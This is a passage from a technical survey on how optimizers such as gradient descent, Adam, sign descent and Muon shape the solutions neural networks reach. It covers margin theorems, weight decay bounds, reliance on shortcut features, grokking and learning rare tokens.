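The best direction depends on the norm. Suppose every positive example is (2, 1) and every negative one is (−2, −1), so the first feature is twice as strong as the second. Any weight vector w with 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 classifies every example correctly.

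- Under the ℓ2 norm, the root of the sum of squared weights, the best direction is (2, 1), with a margin of √5 ≈ 2.24.
- Under the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute weight, the best direction is (1, 1), with a margin of 3. Raising the second weight to the level of the first costs nothing under this norm.

The two classifiers agree on all the training data but disagree on the new input (1, −1.5), where the features conflict. The ℓ2 solution gives it a score of 0.5 and the ℓ∞ solution −0.5. The solutions differ more as the second feature gets weaker. If that feature's value were 0.01 instead of 1, the ℓ2 solution would give it 1/200 of the first feature's weight, while the ℓ∞ solution would still weight both equally.

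In this example, the gradient always lies along (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero stays on that line, while sign descent moves along (1, 1). With many different examples, the solution depends on the exponential tail of the loss. An example with a score of 10 influences the gradient about 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 12, so as the scores grow, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the lowest scores. Steepest descent then raises those scores as fast as its norm allows, which is roughly what maximizing the margin means.

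### Theorems for linear models

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. The gap to that direction shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap requires squaring t, for instance from a thousand to a million.

Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that Adam converges to the solution with the largest ℓ∞ margin, and that it can approach this solution in polynomial time. They analyzed Adam without ε, the small constant in its denominator, using the full dataset at every step and a decaying learning rate.

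Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended these results to several classes, where the classifier is a matrix. The margin is now the smallest gap, across training examples, between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. They proved that, for a family of norms, steepest descent with a fixed step length maximizes the margin under the norm that defines its steps. Sign descent and Adam without ε maximize it under the largest-entry norm, and spectral descent maximizes it under the spectral norm. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the difference between the margin and its maximum shrinks as log t/√t for sign and spectral descent, much faster than for plain gradient descent.

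In the matrix version of the two-feature example, the only training example is the diagonal matrix A with entries 2 and 1, and the score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of A and the weight matrix W. Gradient descent ends with diagonal weights in the ratio 2:1, and spectral descent with a ratio of 1:1. The two methods therefore end at different functions, whereas in the two-layer regression problem they learned the features in a different order but ended at the same function.

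### Neural networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the results to smooth, homogeneous nonlinear networks trained with momentum. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any α > 0 multiplies its output by α^L for some fixed L. One example is a network without biases whose units compute max(0, z)². The norms are the same as in the linear case: ℓ2 for gradient descent with momentum, ℓ∞ for Adam without ε, and the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices for Muon.

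The proof depends on the decaying learning rate. Late in training, the weights move so slowly relative to their size that momentum's average of past gradients almost equals the current gradient. Momentum therefore makes no difference in the limit, and training approximates steepest descent.

The theorem also assumes that training is continuous in time and uses the full dataset and exact orthogonalization. The network must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU unit max(0, z) unless a further condition is added. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction of the weights converges to a solution that classifies every example correctly. Even then, the conclusion is weaker than in the linear case. The limit is a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but in a nonlinear network such a point can be far from the best solution.

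One of their results covers the usual combination of Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights u. The relevant norm is then

max{ (η_A/η_M) · largest spectral norm of the matrices, largest absolute entry of u }

where η_A and η_M are the two base learning rates. If Muon's rate is ten times Adam's, the matrices can have a spectral norm ten times the largest entry of u before they count for more. The ratio of the two learning rates, which people tune for speed, therefore also affects which solution training approaches.

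To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, with ε set to a negligible 10⁻²⁰. Normalized gradient descent achieved the largest ℓ2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) the largest ℓ∞ margins. Signum's ℓ∞ margin was larger than Adam's, as expected if Adam's bias comes from its resemblance to sign descent. The ordering was the same with ordinary ReLU units, so the result may hold without the smoothness assumption used in the proof.

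### Weight decay bounds the spectral norm

With weight decay the weights no longer grow forever, which changes the question. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showed that Muon with weight decay λ solves a constrained problem:

minimize the loss, subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ in the spectral norm

The bound follows from the update, W ← W − η(UVᵀ + λW). The orthogonal matrix UVᵀ has a spectral norm of 1, so it can add at most η to the largest singular value of W in each step, while weight decay removes ηλ times that value. The largest singular value therefore shrinks whenever it exceeds 1/λ, and each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 2, the excess halves within about 350 steps. This argument uses only the bounded size of the update, so it holds for any loss and any amount of gradient noise.

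Convergence to a KKT point of the constrained problem also requires a smooth loss, a learning rate that decays at a suitable speed, initial weights inside the bound, and gradient noise that vanishes as batches grow. At such a point, W has a singular value of 1/λ in every direction where the gradient is not zero. In the matrix example, W would be the identity divided by λ, which weights the two features equally, as the spectral-margin solution does. Xie and Li proved a similar result for AdamW in 2024, where the bound is on the largest entry of W rather than its largest singular value.

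Chen and colleagues checked the bound in several networks. When they trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with λ = 2, all singular values were below 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. The bound also held in a vision transformer and in language models with 100 million and 300 million parameters.

These tests used strong weight decay. Moonshot's scaling of the step raises the bound by a factor of 0.2·√max(n, m), to 128 for a 4,096×4,096 matrix with λ = 0.1. A limit that loose may never constrain the weights, so the theorem doesn't establish that weight decay shapes the solution in every run that uses it.

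### Muon as people run it

All the margin theorems for Muon so far assume exact orthogonalization. The standard implementation divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε = 10⁻⁷, then applies five Newton–Schulz rounds. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that on separable linear problems this implementation instead converges to the largest Frobenius margin, the same solution as gradient descent.

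The reason is that the gradient G vanishes as the loss goes to zero. Once its norm is far below ε, dividing by ‖G‖ + ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε alone, so the matrix that enters the Newton–Schulz rounds is tiny. Five rounds multiply every tiny singular value by the same factor, about 485, and the update becomes

UVᵀ ≈ 485 · G/ε

This is a gradient descent step with a very large learning rate. The approximation error at each step is proportional to ‖G‖², and the errors over all remaining steps have a finite sum. Muon's weights therefore stay within a fixed distance of a gradient descent path. Since the weights grow without bound along both paths, this distance does not affect their limiting direction.

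The theorem covers momentum and any fixed number of orthogonalization rounds with a suitable polynomial. DeepSeek's ten-round schedule also meets the conditions because it amounts to one fixed polynomial. Better orthogonalization alone doesn't solve the problem if the number of rounds stays fixed.

Removing ε doesn't restore the spectral solution either. In the matrix example with ε = 0, five standard rounds give weights in the ratio 0.62:1, so the weaker feature gets more weight than the stronger one. This is neither the Frobenius ratio of 2 nor the spectral ratio of 1. It reflects the standard coefficients, which don't bring the singular values exactly to 1. The older cubic iteration converges to exact orthogonalization, so it behaves better as the number of rounds rises:

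| Newton–Schulz rounds | ε | Cubic iteration | Muon's standard iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Positive | Frobenius | Frobenius |
| Fixed number | Zero | Can be neither | Can be neither |
| Towards infinity | Zero | Spectral | Can fail to settle |
| Growing during training | Positive, fixed | Spectral | Open question |
| Growing during training | Adjusted to the gradient | Not studied | Spectral |

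The number of rounds needs to grow only logarithmically with the step count t, because each round multiplies a tiny singular value by a constant, while the gradient shrinks no faster than about 1/t. For the cubic iteration, Wu and colleagues prove that 2·ln(t + 2)/ln 1.5 rounds are enough, or 35 at step 1,000 and 69 at step one million. Their proof for the standard iteration uses fewer rounds, but it relies on an artificial choice of ε that depends on the current gradient and a random number.

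In simulations on five small datasets, three cubic rounds with ε = 0.1 favoured the Frobenius margin, while the growing schedule stayed close to exact orthogonalization over 300,000 steps. In the matrix example, practical Muon's weights drifted towards the ratio of 2, and the drift came earlier with larger ε.

The size of ε determines how long this takes. On the matrix example, with ε = 10⁻⁷ and the paper's learning rate of 0.05, a rough calculation suggests that the optimizer starts taking gradient-like steps after about 200 steps, when the score is about 23. From then on, the score grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To turn towards a new direction, the weights must grow by about as much as they already have, which means adding another 23 to the score. That would take nearly 100 billion steps.

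### Adam's constant and small batches

Adam's own ε has the same effect. Researchers already knew that Adam with a positive ε eventually reaches the ℓ2 margin, but Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that it first comes close to the best ℓ∞ margin and stays there long after its steps have become gradient-like. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after a time proportional to (ln 1/ε)², but reaching a given ℓ2 margin larger than that of any ℓ∞ solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

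They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on 100 images of the digits 3 and 6, for 100,000 updates with eight random seeds. Their reference points were the ℓ2 margins that sign descent and gradient descent reached on the same data. The table gives medians, with the remaining gap as a share of the distance between the two reference points.

| ε | Updates until steps are gradient-like | Gap to gradient descent at that point | Gap after 100,000 updates |
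|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,106 | 68% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ (PyTorch's default) | 2,970 | 77% | 70% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4,808 | 82% | 78% |

Adam classified all the training images correctly within about ten updates. By the time its steps became gradient-like, it had moved about a quarter of the way from the sign-descent reference towards the gradient-descent one. With the default constant, another 97,000 gradient-like updates closed only a small part of the gap, and Adam ended between the two references.

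Small batches are a more practical threat to Adam's ℓ∞ bias. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam without ε and with one example per step. They constructed datasets on which it converges to the ℓ2 margin, while full-batch Adam converges to the ℓ∞ margin. One consists of four positive examples:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4)

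All entries of an example have the same absolute value, so the squared gradient for that example is the same in every coordinate. Adam's running average v is therefore the same in every coordinate too, and dividing by √v only changes the length of the step. If each step used the full dataset, v would instead hold the square of the averaged gradient, which differs between coordinates because positive and negative entries partly cancel, by different amounts in each.

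On general data, single-example Adam can end at neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ solution. With ten random points in 50 dimensions, it finished closer to the ℓ2 direction than to the ℓ∞ one. SGD keeps its ℓ2 bias at any batch size. Baek and colleagues proved that Signum also keeps its ℓ∞ bias at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. Signum averages the gradients before taking the sign, so most of the noise cancels before it can affect the sign. Muon also averages before it orthogonalizes, which suggests that high momentum would preserve its bias too.

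### How much of this real training reaches

Language models never get near these limits. The margin theorems apply once the training loss is almost zero, and a language model's loss can't get that low on varied text because the next word is often unpredictable. The theorems better describe small classifiers and image models that train for many passes over the same data.

For runs that stop early, the idealized theorems may be a better guide than the ones that describe the true limit. Fan and colleagues argue this for Adam because ε is so small that training normally ends before all the gradients fall below it. The same reasoning applies to Muon, where ε matters only if it is large enough relative to the norm of a whole matrix. Adam's ε can matter sooner because its effect depends on the size of single entries, which are much smaller. If a gradient of norm 1 were spread evenly over a trillion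 weights, each entry would be 10⁻⁶, only 100 times the default ε. In a very large model, some of Adam's steps could therefore resemble gradient descent long before the loss is small.

The bound from weight decay doesn't require the loss to approach zero, and it took effect within hundreds of steps in the ResNet test. Of the results here, this bound is the most likely to carry over to large models, provided weight decay is strong enough for it to matter.

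None of the theorems determines which solution generalizes better. Fan and Szepesvári point out that Adam's late drift from one margin to the other can raise or lower accuracy on new data, depending on the data distribution. In the two-feature example, the ℓ∞ solution generalizes better if the weak feature really predicts the class and worse if it matched the labels by chance, and the training data are the same in both cases.

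## Small experiments on shortcuts and shared rules

Researchers who build a dataset know which of its features are reliable, and can test a trained network on examples where the features predict different labels. The first such experiments used only SGD.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks with plain SGD on two-class problems, such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10 photos. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for, using

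I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

F is the network's prediction, L is the linear classifier's prediction, and Y is the label. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures how much F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) measures how much more F reveals about Y once L is known. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of I(F; Y). On one CIFAR-10 task, it accounted for 80% when the two performed equally well, while a random classifier of the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The network later learned more complicated functions but kept what it had learned in the linear phase. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this as part of the reason networks generalize well.

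The same bias can do harm. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photo. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half identified the class. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly from the digit alone. Shuffling the photos among the test images did not change the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photos alone. In a synthetic dataset, networks trained with SGD relied on a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy rather than complex ones that allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues reported that this reliance on the simplest feature persisted when they changed the optimizer.

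### Why Adam bends the boundary

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam is less prone to this bias than SGD. Their central example is a two-class problem in the plane. In one version, the positive class has two round clusters, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative class has one, centred at (−0.375, 0). The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the positive centres from the negative one using only the first coordinate. The best boundary is the bent line x₁ = −|x₂|/2, which is 0.335 from all three centres, whereas the vertical line is only 0.225 from the positive ones.

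The network has a single layer of ReLU units:

f(x) = Σ aₖ max(0, wₖ·x)

Each output weight aₖ is fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the vectors wₖ. For infinite data and a loss linear in the score, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient flow turns every wₖ towards the horizontal axis, which gives the vertical boundary. Sign descent, which is Adam without averaging, aligns wₖ with (1, 1) for about half the units with aₖ = 1, with (1, −1) for the other half, and with (−1, 0) for the units with aₖ = −1. Adding up the units gives the boundary x₁ = −|x₂|/3, which is close to the best one.

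The difference arises because the vertical parts of the gradient nearly cancel. For example, if a unit with aₖ = 1 points 10 degrees above the horizontal axis and the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit is active on 99.7% of the upper positive cluster and 95.5% of the lower one. Both clusters pull the unit to the right, but the upper one pulls it up and the lower one pulls it down. The upward pull is only slightly stronger, so the gradient step points just 2 degrees above the axis and turns the unit towards it. The sign step gives the horizontal and vertical components equal size, so it points 45 degrees above the axis.

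For Adam with averaging, Vasudeva and colleagues could solve only a simpler case, in which each cluster shrinks to a point and the network is infinitely wide. With the same cluster positions, their formulas imply that 30% of the units with aₖ = 1 end up tilted away from the axis under gradient descent and 59% under Adam. In this case, gradient descent's boundary is also slightly bent.

In simulations with finite data, Adam's bent boundary raised test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Adam's boundary was straighter when training used batches of 50 examples than when it used the full dataset. This fits the earlier result that noise makes sign-like steps behave more like gradient steps.

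### Adam and SGD on datasets with spurious features

The accuracy gap can be much larger when a correlation in the training data doesn't hold in the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues first added a coloured patch to the corner of handwritten digits, red for 0 and green for 1 and 2, and swapped the colours at test time. They then used Shah's digit-and-photo pictures, with digits that matched the label only 95% of the time, and four standard benchmarks. In these five datasets, a group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The first row of the table gives overall accuracy with the colours swapped, and the other rows give accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

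| Dataset | What the model should use | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a patch | Digit | Patch colour | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and photo (ResNet-18) | Photo | Digit | 0.8 ± 0.4% | 14.2 ± 3.2% |
| Waterbirds | Bird | Background | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
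| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are within the margins of error. The two text benchmarks show large gaps, but SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also much lower (73.0% against 83.7%), so some of its deficit may reflect poor training. SGD was also tuned less, with one learning rate per dataset compared with two for Adam.

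In the digit-and-photo experiment, the network trained with Adam did better than the one trained with SGD but still followed the digit most of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 14.2%, while guessing between the two classes would give 50%. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training pictures, Adam's worst-group accuracy fell to 0.2%, against zero for SGD. This may explain why Shah and colleagues saw the same reliance under every optimizer. Their digits always matched the label, so the digit alone was enough to classify every training picture.

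The networks trained with Adam contained more information about the photos. Vasudeva and colleagues kept each network's trained representation and refitted only the last layer, using data in which the digit and photo matched half the time. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD. Both networks had therefore learned to represent the photo, but their original last layers mostly didn't use it.

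In a synthetic task with yes-or-no inputs, a simple, spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and a complicated function of eight inputs always did. Networks trained with SGD and Adam both learned the simple feature early. The SGD networks kept it while slowly learning part of the complicated function, but the Adam networks soon dropped it. At the end of training, test accuracy was 99.2% with Adam and 89.5% with SGD. The gap also depended on the random initialization; with a different one, accuracy was 99.0% with Adam and 95.5% with SGD.

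*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2025) extended the comparison to Muon and Shampoo. In a training set of digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, the strongest directions of variation encoded colour, and only weaker ones encoded the digit's shape. Muon learned to classify the digits whose colour didn't match their label earlier than normalized gradient descent or sign descent, both with momentum, as the theory of spectral descent predicts for a weak feature. On the digit-and-photo pictures, Muon outperformed SGD throughout training, though Adam eventually caught up with Muon.

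The same study searched widely over settings for every optimizer, which addresses the doubt about tuning. On MultiNLI and CelebA, all optimizers had similar average accuracy, but Muon and Shampoo did better than SGD on the worst group. Adam did better than both on MultiNLI, so these results favour Muon over SGD but not over Adam. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss had a stronger effect than switching to Muon, but that requires knowing the groups in advance.

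### A faint pixel favours SGD

All these datasets have a prominent shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues asked what happens when it is faint. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a location that depended on the label, so the pixel alone identified the digit. They then trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on four sets:

- digits with the correct pixel, as in training
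- digits without a pixel
- digits with the pixel of the digit before, where the right answer is the digit
- the same images, where the right answer is the pixel.

The last two sets show which feature wins when they conflict, because no prediction can be right on both.

When the pixel's intensity was 1, SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than Muon did. At the end of training, SGD's network followed the digit more often than the pixel, and Muon's did the opposite. SGD's network still favored the digit when trained for 100 epochs. Adam also did worse than SGD here.

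Dragutinović and colleagues then made the pixel brighter and recorded the highest accuracy each network reached during training, measured on digits without the pixel. SGD was more accurate when the pixel was faint, but Muon overtook it as the pixel got brighter. The same switch occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, though here they measured accuracy on the conflicting images.

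In a linear model, doubling the pixel's intensity doubles its correlation with the label, so gradient descent learns the pixel earlier relative to other features. The pixel still predicts the label exactly as well as before. This makes the experiment a cleaner test than comparing datasets, which differ in many ways at once.

The difference in strength can also explain why the two studies of marked digits had different results. The coloured patch in one study covers four pixels and has only two versions, whereas the single pixel in the other has ten possible locations, each used in a tenth of the images. By a rough calculation for a linear model, the patch's correlation with the label is about nine times as strong as the pixel's, if both have full brightness. Because SGD favours strong features, it would then tend to use the patch but not the pixel.

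A network that relies on the pixel can still encode the digit. Dragutinović and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly, whether SGD or Muon had trained the network. The optimizer changed how much weight each feature had in the prediction. By contrast, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proposed that a network forgets all other features if the simple ones are enough to classify the training set.

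The comparison by best accuracy has a practical limitation, because stopping SGD at the right moment requires a test set without the shortcut, and anyone who has such a set already knows what the shortcut is.

### One shared rule or many separate ones

A network can also fail to generalize by learning each case separately instead of learning one rule that covers them all. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task that has seven input domains and seven output domains. The setup is a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Every input domain encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network must map each number to a fixed vector. Each domain has its own linear input or output layer, but all domains share a 64×64 hidden matrix.

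Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain. The network trained with SGD also got the other 35 right, and its hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, which is all the task requires. The network trained with spectral descent fit the 14 trained combinations equally well but failed on the rest, and its hidden matrix had a much higher effective rank.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain SGD's success by counting pathways. A direction in the hidden matrix that is used by all domains receives gradient from every trained combination, while a direction used by one combination receives gradient only from that one. The shared direction therefore grows faster, and because early growth is exponential, it soon dominates. Orthogonalization removes this advantage by making all directions grow at the same rate.

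The batches may make matters worse because each contains one example from each of the 14 combinations. The gradient of the hidden matrix can therefore have up to 14 non-zero singular values, although the task needs only 4. Spectral descent moves the weights equally along all 14 directions. The experiment does not show whether Muon's momentum would filter out some of the unneeded ones.

The cycle task tests something similar in a small transformer. Each sequence starts at a number from 1 to 8 and keeps adding the same skip, going back to 1 after 8. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence can run 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The model was trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on −2. At least two shared rules would work for every skip once the model has seen enough of the sequence. It can add the last difference again or copy the number from eight places earlier, since every sequence returns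 to the same number after eight steps.

The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each and trained for 40,000 steps. With SGD, it predicted sequences with the unseen skip −2 almost as well as those with the trained skip 2. With Muon, it learned the trained skips but did poorly on −2. The SGD-trained model had weights close to low rank and relied more on one head, while the Muon-trained model used both heads about equally. The result was the same with three or four heads, and with −1 as the unseen skip instead of −2. Models trained with Adam or AdamW also failed on the unseen skip.

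SGD's advantage in this task depends on the model's architecture and loss. The model had no layer normalization and no fully connected layers between the attention layers, and it was trained with squared error. Dragutinović and colleagues found that adding either component, or switching to cross-entropy loss, was enough to stop SGD from generalizing to the unseen skip. SGD also did poorly with smaller attention heads. Production language models have both components and use cross-entropy, so the cycle task is weak evidence that SGD would help them learn shared rules.

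Muon's failure was harder to fix. Neither more weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped. Muon also failed with a single head per layer, so splitting related skips between heads can't be the whole explanation. Gradually unfreezing the weights, head by head and row by row, did help AdamW. This imitates the order in which gradient descent activates them, but how well it worked depended heavily on the learning rate.

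### Muon and delayed generalization

Another group of experiments seems to contradict these. A network trains on part of a table of modular sums, such as 60 + 50 = 13 (mod 97), and must fill in the rest. It often memorizes the training sums quickly, does no better than chance on the others for a long time, and then suddenly gets almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

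*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared Muon and AdamW in a transformer on several small tasks, mostly modular arithmetic, with the same weight decay. With Muon, accuracy on held-out examples first reached 95% after 102.89 epochs on average, about a third fewer than the 153.09 with AdamW.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, traced Muon's faster grokking to orthogonalization. On modular addition, Muon crossed the 95% threshold after 1,856 steps on average, compared with 2,372 for AdamW and 3,088 for Muon without orthogonalization. On subtraction, AdamW was faster, taking 5,850 steps to Muon's 8,925, and Muon failed in one of five runs. Much of Muon's delay came from a scale factor in its implementation. Without that factor, Muon took 6,230 steps, still slightly more than AdamW.

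The two optimizers also led to different solutions for addition. A known method represents each number as an angle on a few circles, each with its own frequency, and adds the angles. After training with AdamW, the table that turns numbers into vectors was concentrated on a few frequencies, as in this method. In the Muon runs, the table was spread almost evenly over all frequencies, even though AdamW trained it in both cases. Wang measured this with a coarse summary, which doesn't establish which algorithm the Muon networks use.

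In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) found that Muon reached 95% accuracy sooner than AdamW but was less likely to stay there. Over five runs each, the median was 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW. However, they had chosen AdamW's settings for stability, and with the fastest settings for both, Muon took 5,400 steps and AdamW 6,300. All nine Muon configurations they tried later lost test accuracy, as did four of the seven AdamW configurations that had generalized. In the five-run comparison, Muon then spent far more time below 95% than AdamW did, with accuracy as low as 16%. Wang, who used a much lower learning rate for Muon in the main experiment, found Muon steadier than AdamW.

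These collapses don't seem to be a return to memorization. Janati and colleagues fitted a new output layer to the collapsed networks, using only training examples, and recovered at least 98.2% accuracy on held-out examples. The damage came from the original output layer, which AdamW trains even in a Muon run. Rounding errors in the loss contributed. Computing the loss more accurately prevented the collapse in all five networks through step 100,000, but it didn't prevent a similar collapse in networks with normalization layers.

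### Why the results differ

The arithmetic studies and the cycle task make different comparisons. The arithmetic studies compare Muon with AdamW, which also failed on the unseen skip, so Muon's lead doesn't show how either optimizer would compare with SGD. These studies leave out SGD partly because it is hard to train a network with it in this setting. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that plain SGD reached only 1.9% accuracy on the training examples after 20,000 steps, using the settings at which AdamW succeeded in all three runs. That test used a single learning rate and no momentum.

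In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) used simpler networks to compare SGD with a method that makes all singular values of the gradient equal, which amounts to spectral descent. On modular addition and multiplication, this method generalized after a few epochs, long before SGD did. So the baseline can't be the only reason for the conflict, since equalized updates also beat SGD here.

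Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob attribute delayed generalization to differences in strength between directions. In their model, the label depends only on a strong feature, but the network starts with a large random weight on a weak one. Removing that weight hardly lowers the training loss, so gradient descent needs about 1/ε steps to do it, where ε is the weak feature's variance. During that time, the network fits the training data but fails on the test data, in which the weak feature matters more. Equalizing the updates across directions removes the delay. In a network learning addition modulo 97, the largest singular value of the gradient was likewise far above the smallest throughout training.

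If this account is right, learning all directions at equal speed helps in modular arithmetic, where generalization requires progress along weak directions, but removes the shared rule's lead in the routing task, where that rule lies along the strongest directions. Weight decay may also matter because it can erode a memorized solution during the long delay before generalization in the arithmetic runs, though adding it to the cycle task did not help Muon.

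### The stronger feature decides

The evidence on shortcuts supports a conditional rule. SGD is more likely to resist a shortcut that is weaker than the reliable feature, and Muon one that is stronger. Adam usually sides with Muon. The same reasoning extends to shared rules:

| Task | Stronger feature or direction | Better choice | Evidence for the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour (spurious) | Muon | Measured in the images |
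| Digits with a faint pixel | Digit (reliable) | SGD | Experimenters varied the brightness |
| Digits with a bright pixel | Pixel (spurious) | Muon | Experimenters varied the brightness |
| Digit and photo | Digit (spurious) | Muon or Adam | Inferred |
| Routing | Shared mapping (reliable) | SGD | Derived by counting pathways |
| Modular addition and multiplication | Directions other than those that generalization needs | Equalized updates | Gradient measurements and a toy model |

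The pixel experiment supports the rule most directly because only the shortcut's strength changed. The evidence in the digit-and-photo row is partly circular, since the main reason to call the digit the stronger feature is that SGD learns it first. The cycle task doesn't appear in the table because nobody measured the strength of its shared rule, and SGD's advantage disappeared under small changes to the model.

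Resistance to shortcuts is also partial. A network trained with Muon still learns a strong shortcut alongside the reliable feature, and the shortcut can still determine the prediction when the two conflict, as it did under Adam on most of the digit-and-photo pictures.

Choosing an optimizer by this rule requires knowing the shortcut's strength before training. For coloured digits, we can calculate it from the raw pixels. But a negation word in a sentence or the gender of a face doesn't correspond to a single direction in the raw input. The strength of such a shortcut depends on the representation the network has built so far, which depends on the optimizer.

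## Frequent patterns, rare facts and memorization

In text, we can count how often a feature occurs, which is one source of its strength. Text is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few items are very common and most are rare, but the rare ones together still make up a large share of the total. Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes word counts, the frequency of the kth most common word is proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this law exactly, the ten most common words would make up 26% of all text. Each word outside the top 1,000 would occur less than once in 11,000 words, but together these words would make up 34%.

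A model can't do well without learning a tail of that size. A language model that fails on every rare word gets a third of the text wrong, whereas a classifier that fails on the rare class in a dataset with a 99:1 ratio gets only 1% of the examples wrong.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare words

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that Adam's lead over SGD is larger on language than on images because text contains many rare tokens. They trained the language model GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam lowered the loss on all of them.

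Their simplest model gives each item its own weight wₖ, which should go to zero, and the loss ½Σπₖwₖ², where πₖ is the item's frequency. After t steps of gradient descent,

wₖ(t) = (1 − ηπₖ)ᵗ wₖ(0)

The learning rate η can't go far above 1/π₁, or the weight of the most common item becomes unstable. With η = 1/π₁ and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, the remaining error on the kth item after t steps is (1 − 1/k)ᵗ. The most common item is learned in one step, while the error on the 1,000th takes 693 steps to halve and the error on the 10,000th takes about 6,900. Sign descent moves every weight by η per step, regardless of the item's frequency.

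Kunstner and colleagues tested whether imbalance was the cause, rather than something else about language, by creating it in images. They took the ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and placing a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half the data, while Adam learned both the original and new classes. On ImageNet photos, SGD and Adam did about equally well when all classes were the same size, but Adam did better when class sizes followed Zipf's law.

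The digit experiment used the full dataset at every step, so the problem doesn't come from small batches often missing the rare classes. In a small transformer, replacing each component of the step with its sign helped rare classes more than adding momentum or normalizing the step's length. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

However, imbalance alone isn't enough to slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues constructed imbalanced datasets with nearly orthogonal inputs, and gradient descent fit them quickly. Frequency matters when the many examples of a common item push the weights in the same direction, because their gradients then add up to one large singular value. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, each example pushes the weights in its own direction, so the gradients don't add up this way. Kunstner and colleagues also don't claim that imbalance is the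 only reason for Adam's advantage.

### Storing facts in a matrix

A linear associative memory shows how frequency enters the singular values that Muon equalizes. Give each question a vector s and each answer a vector o. The outer product osᵀ is a matrix that maps the direction s to the direction o, and the memory is a sum of such matrices, one per fact:

W = Σ oᵢsᵢᵀ

If the question vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, multiplying W by sᵢ gives exactly oᵢ, because all the other terms vanish.

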